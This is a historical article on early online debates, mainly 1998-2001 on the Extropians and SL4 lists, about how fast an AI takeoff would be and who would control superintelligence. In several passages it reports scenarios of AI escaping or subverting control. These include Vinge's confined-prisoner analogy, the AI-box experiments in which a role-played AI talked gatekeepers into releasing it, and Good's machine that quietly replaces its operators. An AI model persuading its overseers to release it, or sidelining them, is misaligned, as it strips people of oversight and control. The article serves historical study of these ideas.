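# Early online debates on the speed of AI takeoff and who would control advanced AI

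## The people, the mailing lists and the two questions

In artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from a machine about as capable as a human to a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. People have argued about takeoffs online since the 1990s, first on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology and later on its offshoots and on blogs. They debated how fast the transition would be, and whether a company, a state, a nonprofit or nobody would control the resulting superintelligence. Their answers to the first question tended to influence their answers to the second.

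Both questions were older than the lists. Much of the shared vocabulary came from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

### Good's argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, then uses the improved design to improve itself again.

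Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist by the end of the twentieth century.

Good's steps don't determine how fast the explosion would happen. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series fits within two years. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements are made first, ten generations take 1,023 years. Good's steps hold in both cases, so two people could accept all of them and still disagree about whether the explosion would take a few days or a thousand years.

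### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge, who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, supplied the ideas about speed. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) described four routes to intelligence greater than human. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend on hardware, which had improved on a steady curve for decades. Vinge based his dates on that curve and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

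Vinge called the event "the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces the word in this sense to an article he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but he seems to have meant accelerating technology in general, whereas for Vinge the essence was the creation of superhuman minds.

He argued for speed by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests an invention by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would make a comparable jump, and they would also create even more intelligent minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". He described the result in his best-known phrase, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". If anything, "exponential"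 understates the speed, because exponential growth doubles at a fixed interval and the intervals in his account keep shrinking.

The analogy only partly supports the conclusion, because it gives a reason to expect faster minds to invent faster but no estimate of how much work would still have to wait for experiments, factories or other people. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, or even a day or two. He also described how the event might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it.

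### The lists and what survives of them

People argued about these ideas at length on the Extropians list, which began in 1991 or 1992. The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which two graduate students had started with no money, according to one of them in the Roots of Progress newsletter. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to pass the biological limits of the human body and mind. The prevailing politics was libertarian, so anyone who proposed there that a government should supervise AI was arguing against the dominant view. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, named "intricate and anarchocapitalistic ethics" among the favourite topics. Anarcho-capitalists hold that markets and private contracts can replace the state altogether.

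Eliezer Yudkowsky was posting by November 1996, when he was seventeen. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) signed off with a list of habits that included "Voting for Libertarians". The other regulars most important to the takeoff debates were the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Max More, president of the Extropy Institute. Members also included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and, according to *A double feature on the Extropians*, the three most likely candidates for the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin.

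Yudkowsky wanted something more practical. On 5 April 1999 he announced the Singularitarian list, for people who meant to bring the singularity about as fast as possible. He approved each member himself. Under the charter, members were to go back to the Extropians to discuss philosophy, ethics or whether a given future was desirable. The list opened on 11 April, though its charter mistakenly gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", which was a Thursday.

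The SL4 mailing list, short for "Shock Level Four", received its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It covered superintelligence and other advanced topics, and Yudkowsky (2002) described it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that proposed to build a self-improving AI and to make it "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI that stays benevolent as it improves itself. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. By then much of the argument had moved to blogs. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009.

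The earliest part of the record is missing from the public archives. The original Extropians list was private, for a time open only to paying members, and nobody could forward a post without its author's permission. In August 1996, soon after a public archive had appeared for the list's successor, the subscriber Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, wrote that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost". But when Yudkowsky learned of the missing years in 1999 and compared them to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax because More had practically all of it. Luke Muehlhauser, a later director of the Institute, writing as lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, thought it nearly impossible to get permission from everyone involved to publish it.

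From 1996 on, the public record is large. Wei Dai, a member of the Extropians list, keeps a mirror of it, and the searchable copy that *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduced has grown to about 256,000 messages. SL4 also survives in a mirror. The Singularitarian list is harder to reconstruct because its rules made every post semi-confidential unless the author marked it public. Essays on personal websites disappeared too, sometimes only for a while. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen told SL4 that his paper *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) was gone, and the writer Damien Broderick, who had kept a copy, posted it to the list.

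### Hard and soft takeoff

Because of that gap, nobody can say with confidence who first spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. The earliest known use of the two terms together is in a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians on 16 September 1998, during an organised debate on Vinge's essay. In that message, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) described three possible futures: no singularity, a hard takeoff or a soft takeoff. He gave no durations for them. The term "soft take-off" appears slightly earlier in a critique written for the same debate, *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, where Hanson (1998) put both it and "about a century" in quotation marks. He was apparently quoting an earlier remark by Vinge whose source is unknown.

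Estimates of how long each kind of takeoff would last came later and varied. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a soft takeoff would take years, with even its beginning and end open to debate, and that a hard takeoff would take "perhaps less than 100 hours", without obvious warning signs. In an interview, Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, he said a hard takeoff could take a few months or a few hours and a soft one years or decades. People on the mailing lists settled on a working definition close to the one in the interview. A takeoff is hard if it is too fast for society to respond, which usually means hours to months, and soft if markets and governments have years or decades to respond.

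Vinge's 2005 definition describes a transition that is short and arrives without warning, but a transition can have either property without the other. A one-week takeoff after thirty years of visible progress would be short, yet people could have prepared for it.

Writers also differed on whether a "singularity" is fast by definition. Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, explained the word to the list as a case of runaway intelligence. In his 1998 message, Vinge reduced it to two claims that allow for a slow singularity: that superhuman intelligence is plausible, and that the progress it brings would be harder for us to understand than past advances.

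### Two meanings of control

"Control" caused more confusion because people used it in two senses. It could mean who owns the system, gives it orders and collects the benefits, or whether anyone, including the owner, can make the system do what they intend. For example, a firm may hold every legal right to a system that ignores its instructions, and a dictator may have one that obeys perfectly.

The two senses were already mixed together before the lists existed. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly rise to world domination. That claim is about who rules whom, but Cade also argued that a nation could get full use of the machine only by handing its decisions over to it, in which case the victorious nation would not rule either. Good made a similar point about the off switch in 1970,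 in a passage Muehlhauser also quotes. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots, while its owners remained nominally in charge.

Vinge's 1993 essay is mostly about the second sense. He thought confinement was hopeless and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the masters would feel like about 19,000 years to the prisoner, ample time to find a way out. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran two "AI-box" experiments in which he played a confined AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and both times the gatekeeper let him out. Vinge had no more faith in built-in rules, since he expected any rules strict enough to work to make a machine weaker than competitors without them. When he discussed enhancing human minds, he worried about the first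 sense, fearing "a rather sinister elite".

Bostrom connected the two questions in his contribution to the 1998 *comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He argued that if the builders make no serious mistake, the superintelligence will have its creators' values, and it matters enormously who they are. After a serious mistake, it may end up with values that nobody chose, and then its ownership hardly matters. The remedies can conflict, because someone afraid of a single owner will want many groups to have the technology, and every additional group is another chance of a serious mistake.

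### One week or twenty years

If a laboratory's system reached human level and the takeoff lasted one week, legislatures would not have time to pass a considered law, and courts would not have time to decide a case. A rival that was six months behind at the start would still be almost six months from human level when the takeoff ended. What happened next would be decided by whoever controlled the system at the start, or by the system itself.

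If the same transition takes twenty years, the United States holds five presidential elections along the way. Engineers change employers and take what they know with them, competitors copy the product, and courts decide who pays for the early accidents. The rival's six-month gap is only 2.5 per cent of the total time. Both a libertarian who trusted markets and a social democrat who trusted regulators needed time, which a hard takeoff would not allow.

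The speed of takeoff does less to determine who would control advanced AI than it seemed to. Institutions can act before a takeoff begins, and Vinge wrote that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions. Institutions that have time to act also might not use it well. Vinge expected that even governments "in deadly fear" of the singularity would keep moving towards it, because each advance in automation brings a competitive advantage and a ban would hand that advantage to someone else.

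In the same set of 1998 comments, More questioned the assumption that a takeoff would be fast. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines before it could change much, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. If he was right, the markets and organisations that a hard takeoff was supposed to sweep aside would help prevent one.

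## The 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity: how fast, and why

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that people who talked about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. From 6 to 20 September, Vinge, the commenters and anyone else who wished to join argued about it on the Extropians list. A selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserves many of the main exchanges.

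Hanson had invited Good, Minsky, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec to comment, but none did. Most of the commenters were list regulars or science-fiction writers.

Many of the comments attacked Vinge's claim that the world after the singularity would be "unknowable". Vinge weakened this to "qualitatively less understandable", and on 7 September Hanson told the list that the change mostly satisfied him. He wrote that the central issue was now timing. Most people would accept that our descendants might become almost anything in a billion years. Vinge expected changes of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted to know why.

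### Vinge's odds

In his 16 September message describing hard and soft takeoffs, Vinge also ranked the futures he thought most likely. He called betting on them "really foolish" and gave no percentages.

1. A very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", in which superhuman intelligence arises across a network of many small processors.
2. No singularity, because programmers never get beyond ordinary software engineering and cannot manage the complexity of large systems.
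3. A tie between intelligence amplification, in which computers enhance human minds, and "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually merge into one global organism. Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very gentle takeoff.

A 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies describes his favourite scenario, a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which merge for large problems and split up again for small ones. This differs from the usual picture, in which a laboratory builds one machine and then rules through it. A company or state would struggle to say which machine in Vinge's scenario it was supposed to control, so a hard takeoff doesn't have to leave one owner in charge.

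With the runner-up scenario, Vinge proposed a mock law called "Murphy's Counterpoint", under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, thirty years would make hardware about 33,000 times better and move software up by fifteen equal steps. Vinge did not claim the Counterpoint was true, and he admitted he had not defined the effectiveness of software.

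Computer chess later supplied a possible example. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes more than thirty years in which the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly while computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. But whether the progress looks linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points gives a player an expected score of 64 per cent, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A linear rise in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

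Vinge also named signs that would show which outcome was more likely. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programming remained deterministic engineering, and on the singularity if the most powerful systems came to depend on unpredictable, biological methods. He thought people might be describing such systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of specifying line by line, took over much of AI research from about 2012, so he did well on this test.

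Vinge expected the transition to be "superfast" but hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be much safer. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. Each would spy on the other and take greater risks as they got closer to superintelligence. The belief in a fast takeoff would then be dangerous even if it was wrong, because it would give both governments a reason to hurry.

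### Whether faster processors mean faster progress

Vinge's argument for speed was still the analogy with evolution from his 1993 essay. Hanson restated the analogy as a rule that faster processors bring faster progress, and gave two reasons to doubt it. Human progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

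The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold. If their total power kept growing, he argued, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and might eventually be millions of times greater. Hanson answered that even then, total computing power would double only about every two years. The world economy takes roughly two decades to double, so growth at that rate would be extraordinary, but he doubted that it was fast enough for Vinge's singularity.

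Yudkowsky argued that computers had not sped up progress in the twentieth century because they were not intelligent. Once they were, progress would be proportional to their speed, other things being equal, as long as either problem-solving was the main bottleneck or the tools that act on the physical world worked just as fast. His reply addresses Hanson's point about computers, but most of the later disagreement between the two sides was about that condition.

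The participants also discussed who would benefit. Finney imagined ideas coming out of laboratories faster than society could adopt them, so that some people raced ahead while others held back. Hanson said the economy had always had more ideas than it could use. Yudkowsky expected no such division between people. He argued that if superhuman minds controlled nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), it would take over the whole world or none of it, "not just the rich parts".

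Vinge did not join the discussion at this level of detail. After Vinge's message with his odds, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had concluded that Vinge's opinions about timing were not part of his definition of the singularity, and that Vinge would not defend them. Hanson had wanted either to hear Vinge defend his vision or to reach a consensus that Vinge had no coherent analysis for it. Yudkowsky objected that Vinge was busy and that someone else's analysis would do as well. By 17 September, Hanson thought Yudkowsky was the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth.

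### The recursive Moore's law

On 18 September Hanson quoted a calculation from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

The calculation starts from Moore's law. Human engineers take about two years to double the speed of computers. Suppose that computers become as capable as those engineers, which the passage expects around 2035, and take over the job. The first doubling still takes two years. But the new researchers run on the hardware they have just improved, so they now think twice as fast, and their next two years of work fit into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

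2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the speed becomes infinite, a singularity in the mathematical sense. Yudkowsky called this projection "fairly pessimistic" because in it the machines become faster but no smarter.

A four-year takeoff is soft on the usual definition, but most of the change in this one comes near the end. After three and a half years the computers are only eight times as fast as at the start, and a government that began to take the process seriously then would have six months left. The computers pass a thousand times their original speed about a day and a half before the takeoff ends.

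### When each doubling is harder than the last

In his comment on Vinge, Hanson had already questioned an assumption behind this kind of calculation. He wrote that people imagine an engineer trying to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and assume the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. But if engineers make the easiest improvements first, the remaining ones are harder.

Adding this objection to Yudkowsky's sum shows its effect, though this illustration does not come from either of them. Suppose each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the one before, and the first takes 2 years. The second takes 2*k* years of work by researchers who are twice as fast, so it takes *k* calendar years. Each interval is *k*/2 times the previous one, and as long as *k* is below 2, the intervals add up to 4/(2 − *k*) years.

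| *k* | Years taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | infinite speed after 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | infinite speed after 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | steady exponential growth |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | growth that keeps slowing down |

The objection matters even if it doesn't rule out an explosion. Someone who puts *k* at 1.5 and someone who puts it at 1.9 both expect an explosion, but they disagree by 32 years about when it finishes. If *k* is above 2, the same feedback continues but doesn't produce an explosion.

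Hanson cited evidence from several fields that the work gets harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. And for decades computers had made chip designers more capable without speeding up Moore's law because, he wrote, "their design tasks got harder."

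The chip example is the closest to Yudkowsky's case, but it is not enough to determine *k*. A constant doubling time shows only that the work became harder at about the same rate as the engineers became more effective. If better tools and extra staff made the whole effort 20 per cent more effective with each doubling, *k* was 1.2, and machine researchers would finish in five years. If the effort became twice as effective each time, *k* was 2 and they would never finish. To choose between these values, the list's members needed figures on how fast the research effort had grown.

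On 18 September Hanson asked whether anyone had figures for the number of people in hardware research. He believed the number had grown over half a century without a matching fall in hardware's doubling time, and he doubted that having twice as many researchers next year would halve that time. He also considered whether the relevant quantity might be the thinking power of all humanity, but the world's population had tripled since 1930 and hardware progress had not sped up to match that either. The selected posts contain no reply with figures.

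A decade later Yudkowsky accepted part of this. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with much older computers, or received much better ones from the future. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen or nineteen, because computing power was not what limited the engineers. That weakens the historical evidence on both sides, because if the computers of the time contributed little to the research, past progress can't show what happens when computers do all of it.

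In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down its "return on investment curves", so that everyone could see which assumptions history had contradicted. The number *k* is a very simple example of such a curve, but nobody estimated one during the 1998 discussion.

### Experiments, factories and other people

More raised a different objection in his comment, that even a very fast mind would need to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people and companies to cooperate. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work around the machines. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

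This objection changes the sum more than Hanson's does. If, for example, every doubling in the original series takes an extra six months for experiments and manufacturing that no amount of thinking can shorten, the intervals shrink towards six months instead of zero, and speed never becomes infinite. The first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in speed, take about nine years, and the next ten take five. But if the unavoidable delay is one week, the first ten take about four years and ten weeks, and later ones follow almost weekly. More was right that a delay of any fixed length prevents the mathematical singularity. Whether it leaves institutions enough time depends on its length, which he didn't estimate.

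Bostrom argued that the transition could be fast even if no one solved the problem of AI software. In *The nanotech-uploading argument*, he assumed that nanotechnology would let people scan human brains and run the copied minds on computers as "uploads". He cited Drexler's sketch of a computer the size of a sugar cube with about a million times the processing power of a human brain. A mind running a million times faster than normal would experience a year in about half a minute.

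Hanson declined to discuss uploads, saying that Vinge rejected the scenario, but a few days later Vinge said he hadn't written it off. He did call it weak superhumanity, because the uploads would be faster without being greater minds. Bostrom had avoided the software problem by assuming advanced nanotechnology, which still doesn't exist. More's objection also applies to uploads, since an upload that needs a month-long experiment would wait more than 80,000 years of its own time for the result.

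The length of these delays also affected the question of control. In his comment, the researcher Anders Sandberg compared how fast a technology improves with how fast knowledge of it spreads. One group can pull away from everyone else only if improvement is faster. He doubted that this would happen with superintelligence, because competing groups and early prototypes would already exist, and a project that needed specialists in every field could not stay small. The United States built nuclear weapons first but failed to stop other countries from building them. His argument holds if a takeoff takes as long as nuclear weapons took to spread, but not if it takes a few days.

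### Are companies already superintelligent?

Damien Sullivan thought that the discussion had overlooked superhuman intelligences that already existed. On 13 September Sullivan argued that language, money, writing and law allow people to form companies whose abilities exceed those of any member. Companies build Boeing 747s, for example, though no single person fully understands one. Similarly, a human chief executive makes decisions that depend on a superhuman amount of earlier work by other people. Sullivan concluded that the singularity had already happened or was under way, and suggested that direct links between minds might transform individual lives but look to an economist like only "a modest increase in GNP".

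If he was right, the question of control was an old one, and societies already had some answers to it in company law, taxes and elections. A company is a limited model for a superintelligence, though, because it can divide a problem among thousands of people but cannot make any of them think a thousand times faster, and it takes years to replace its staff. The companies of 1998 were evidence that superhuman abilities can coexist with ordinary politics when they develop slowly, but gave no evidence of what would happen without the human limits on their speed.

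Sullivan also challenged the recursive Moore's law. Yudkowsky had described past progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan replied that chip designers already used each generation of chips to design the next one. This feedback loop had been running for years and had produced ordinary exponential growth. He saw no reason for the next stage to be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Yudkowsky could answer that the loop would become stronger once machines did all the work, but he would still need to estimate how much stronger, because a stronger loop may produce only a faster exponential.

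### The "Human AI to superhuman" thread

The longest argument about speed began on 7 September. More had said in his comment that he expected human-level AI but saw no reason it should quickly lead to superintelligence. Humans already had human-level intelligence, he argued, and cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection anyone had raised.

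His answer depended on the design of a seed AI, his term for an AI that starts below human level and is built to redesign itself. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) had announced a long, half-finished document about how to build one, and *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) set out how he expected such an AI to develop.

The argument uses three quantities. Power is the computing hardware available to the AI, which is fixed in the short term. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence is the result of the two. A more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and so makes it more intelligent again.

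Whether this process continues depends on the size of each gain compared with the last. For example, if each gain makes possible another that is half as large, an initial improvement of 10 points leads to 5, then 2.5, and the AI levels off 20 points above its starting level. If each gain is instead 10 per cent larger than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times the size of the first. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck for a while, probably until it understood its own architecture, and then to improve in a "sharp snap" that would take it past human level before it stopped.

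He gave two reasons why the AI would not stop at human level. The first was that a machine that gained human abilities would also keep its abilities as a machine. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. If this Kasparov wondered how to get a queen to a certain square, he could examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI with a similar combination of skills in programming would be far better than its builders at improving itself.

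The second concerned why humans have stayed at roughly the same level. Yudkowsky admitted that this might point to a barrier that would stop AIs too. But he pointed out that people don't wire their own brains; a much simpler biological process does that, following instructions from the genes. We therefore can't infer from human history what happens when a mind redesigns itself. That is a good answer to More's remark about cognitive scientists, who could study brains but couldn't rewrite them. It removes a reason to expect a barrier at human level, but doesn't show that getting past that level is easy. *Singularity Analysis* repeatedly concedes that More could be right, and allows that an AI with the wrong balance of hardware and efficiency might remain at human level for years, though Yudkowsky put the upper limit at ten.

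Hanson asked what these conclusions were based on, if not other cases in which intelligence had grown. He concluded from such cases that people make the easy improvements first, that growth takes place across a whole society instead of inside one creature, and that most growth consists of many small steps. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of large, easy improvements.

Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He considered the historical cases irrelevant because evolution had improved humans from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. But in the same message he used history as evidence for "breakthroughs and bottlenecks", citing the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons and a few large successes in AI research. Hanson pointed out the inconsistency. He added that the sharp transitions in human history had changed the rate of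 growth, not the level reached; the number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

They also disagreed about the history of AI. Hanson argued that if a handful of insights accounted for most of its progress, anyone could learn to be a good AI programmer from one short page. He cited Douglas Lenat, who had written EURISKO, a program that improved its own rules of thumb. That work had convinced Lenat that further progress required huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, and he had started the Cyc project to collect them by hand. Yudkowsky countered that the main insight of general relativity can fit in two sentences and still take years to understand. "Lenat's wrong," he wrote, and noted that Cyc had failed to reach its major goals. The language models of the 2020s give some support to both views, since they absorb an enormous number of small facts, as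 Lenat thought necessary, but learn them from text by a few general methods.

Yudkowsky then expressed his central claim as an equation. In human progress, an outside process such as evolution determines how fast intelligence *y* improves. In a seed AI, the rate of improvement depends on *y* itself, so *y*′ = *P*(*y*). This is a fair description of self-improvement, but it fits every row of the table above. If the rate is proportional to *y*, growth is exponential, as it is when *k* = 2. If it is proportional to *y*², *y* becomes infinite on a definite date, as it does when *k* = 1. If it is proportional to the square root of *y*, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The equation cannot show that a takeoff will be fast until someone specifies *P*. Yudkowsky didn't rely on it for that, and when he listed the stages he expected in the same post, he placed the sudden snap under the heading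 "Begin guesses".

Yudkowsky came closest to answering Hanson's point about diminishing returns in *Re: AI big wins*. He imagined a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer with every rung, quickly at first and then by less and less. A climber who cannot reach the next rung after a few attempts will almost certainly never reach it, and will hang there until a human helps. Progress would therefore either continue to the top or stop. But this conclusion holds only if the rungs are far apart. If progress consists of many small improvements, as Hanson believed, the rungs are close together, and the climber could keep rising more and more slowly for a long time.

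When Hanson asked which historical comparisons he would accept, Yudkowsky answered "None, of course". His hypothesis was that an AI with about five times human intelligence would very quickly reach nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. He said that only people with technical knowledge could understand the reasons for believing this. Hanson asked why he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth if so many experts agreed. Another subscriber doubted that more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's standard of expertise.

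### From one hour to one year

Yudkowsky replied the same day to Hanson's post about the recursive Moore's law. He wrote that his passage only introduced the idea of positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for continuing the doublings forever or for assuming that AIs would have the same abilities as human engineers. He had meant the scenario as a minimum, since real AIs would become smarter as well as faster, and would have nanotechnology and quantum computers.

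Yudkowsky no longer defended the calculation, so Hanson's criticism of it no longer applied, but the broader objection remained. Smarter machines might shorten the work, but the remaining problems might also become harder, and Yudkowsky gave no reason to think the first effect would be larger. He argued that positive feedback "vastly speeds things up", but positive feedback can also be slow. For example, a deposit earning compound interest at 3 per cent takes about 23 years to double.

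Yudkowsky's answer to More's point about the physical world was even weaker. He said he had only an amateur's understanding of nanotechnology and quantum computing, and relied on Drexler's assurance that very fast manufacturing was possible. He said he would reassure Drexler in turn if Drexler ever worried about programming such machines. In a parody of the King James Bible that he posted the same day, he wrote that the debaters "placed confidence in their own field above all others".

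He nevertheless offered the most specific forecast of the discussion. Given computing power equal to a human brain's and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific and technological abilities within five years. With substantially less computing power, he thought it would take about ten years. The singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later", an estimate he based on his amateur's knowledge of fast manufacturing.

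The longest time in that range is almost 9,000 times the shortest, but even a year would leave most of the important decisions to the people who had designed the AI. Yudkowsky gave a personal reason for believing that the singularity would happen: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He didn't claim to be the only person who could.

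## Who should build it: a private club, an open-source industry or a nonprofit, 1998-2001

While Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians that he could build a superhuman AI, another thread on the list discussed who should build one. It began on 7 September 1998 with *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, in which Yudkowsky (1998) described how his hopes had changed. He was still sure that the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical, but he no longer assumed that ethical beings would keep humans alive, since they might have a more efficient use for our atoms. He still wanted the singularity because, he argued, some generation would have to choose between it and extinction. He said his commitment stayed about the same whether he put the probability of the darker possibilities at 0 or 90 per cent.

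### The Singularity Club

A subscriber who posted as den Otter didn't share this calm. He replied the same day that people could "command the future" if they reached superintelligence first. He argued that very few people understood what was coming, and that most of those who did were transhumanists, many with scientific or technical talent. He said they should follow the relevant technologies, acquire wealth "by any effective means" and set up their own research facility, which would gradually upload and enhance its human members rather than build AIs.

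Yudkowsky answered on 8 September that the transhumanists had no such advantage. "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power," he wrote, and he thought that if all the Extropians worked together they would only slow things down. He called enhancing humans "too damn slow". To be really effective it had to start in infancy, so it would take at least a decade, probably more, and he couldn't rely on the world lasting that long. He also trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs, and he expected the first enhanced humans to build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind was easier than untangling an evolved one. When another subscriber asked what he meant, Yudkowsky explained that someone had to work out what the brain does and then program it deliberately. He considered neural networks, which later came to dominate the field, a last resort.

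Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to the idea of commanding the future. He said he could not do it even with the complete source code of a seed AI in front of him. He thought that facts about the world would shape a superintelligence far more than its initial conditions would, and that a builder could make those conditions last only by making the AI insane enough to ignore the truth. Vinge had written that people were free to set the initial conditions, but Yudkowsky denied that this freedom was worth much.

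On 9 September den Otter named his proposal the "Singularity Club". He agreed that the lack of money was a major flaw, but he would not trust his life to MIT or to Zyvex, a nanotechnology company Yudkowsky had mentioned, and he wanted to be present when superintelligence was created. Anyone could join the club. Its members would watch each other closely, perhaps in space, where a world war could not reach them. When the technology was ready, they would all upload and enhance themselves at the same time, after which, he wrote, "all bets are off".

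The rule about uploading together makes sense only if the takeoff is very fast. If an upload ran a million times faster than a brain, as in Bostrom's scenario, a member whose upload started one second early would have more than eleven days of thinking time before the others began. The club would have to trust whoever ran the equipment to start all the uploads within a fraction of a second of each other. If enhancement took years to have much effect, a small lead would matter little and the members could correct mistakes as they went.

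Den Otter also described the choice between humans and AIs as a comparison between the risk of a worldwide disaster during the extra time that enhancement would take and the risk that an AI would kill everyone. The comparison depends heavily on the yearly risk of disaster and the length of the delay. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to about 10 per cent, and a yearly risk of 5 per cent adds up to about 40 per cent. Den Otter expected a delay of only a few months or years and hoped to reduce the danger by leaving the planet. Yudkowsky expected a longer delay in a more dangerous world.

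In a message in March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. His most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. His most optimistic date for the AI was 2006, and his earliest date for the war was 2003. Because the war came first in both comparisons, he saw any further delay as close to suicide. Den Otter, who replied to the message, concluded that they needed a spacecraft.

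In another message that day, den Otter said that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the singularity until he himself could transcend. Subscriber Michael Lorrey objected that this was impractical because the first uploads would be expensive. Den Otter agreed that they would be, and saw this as another reason to get rich. But the expense also meant that a club open to everyone would in practice enhance only the people who could pay, the kind of elite that Vinge had called sinister.

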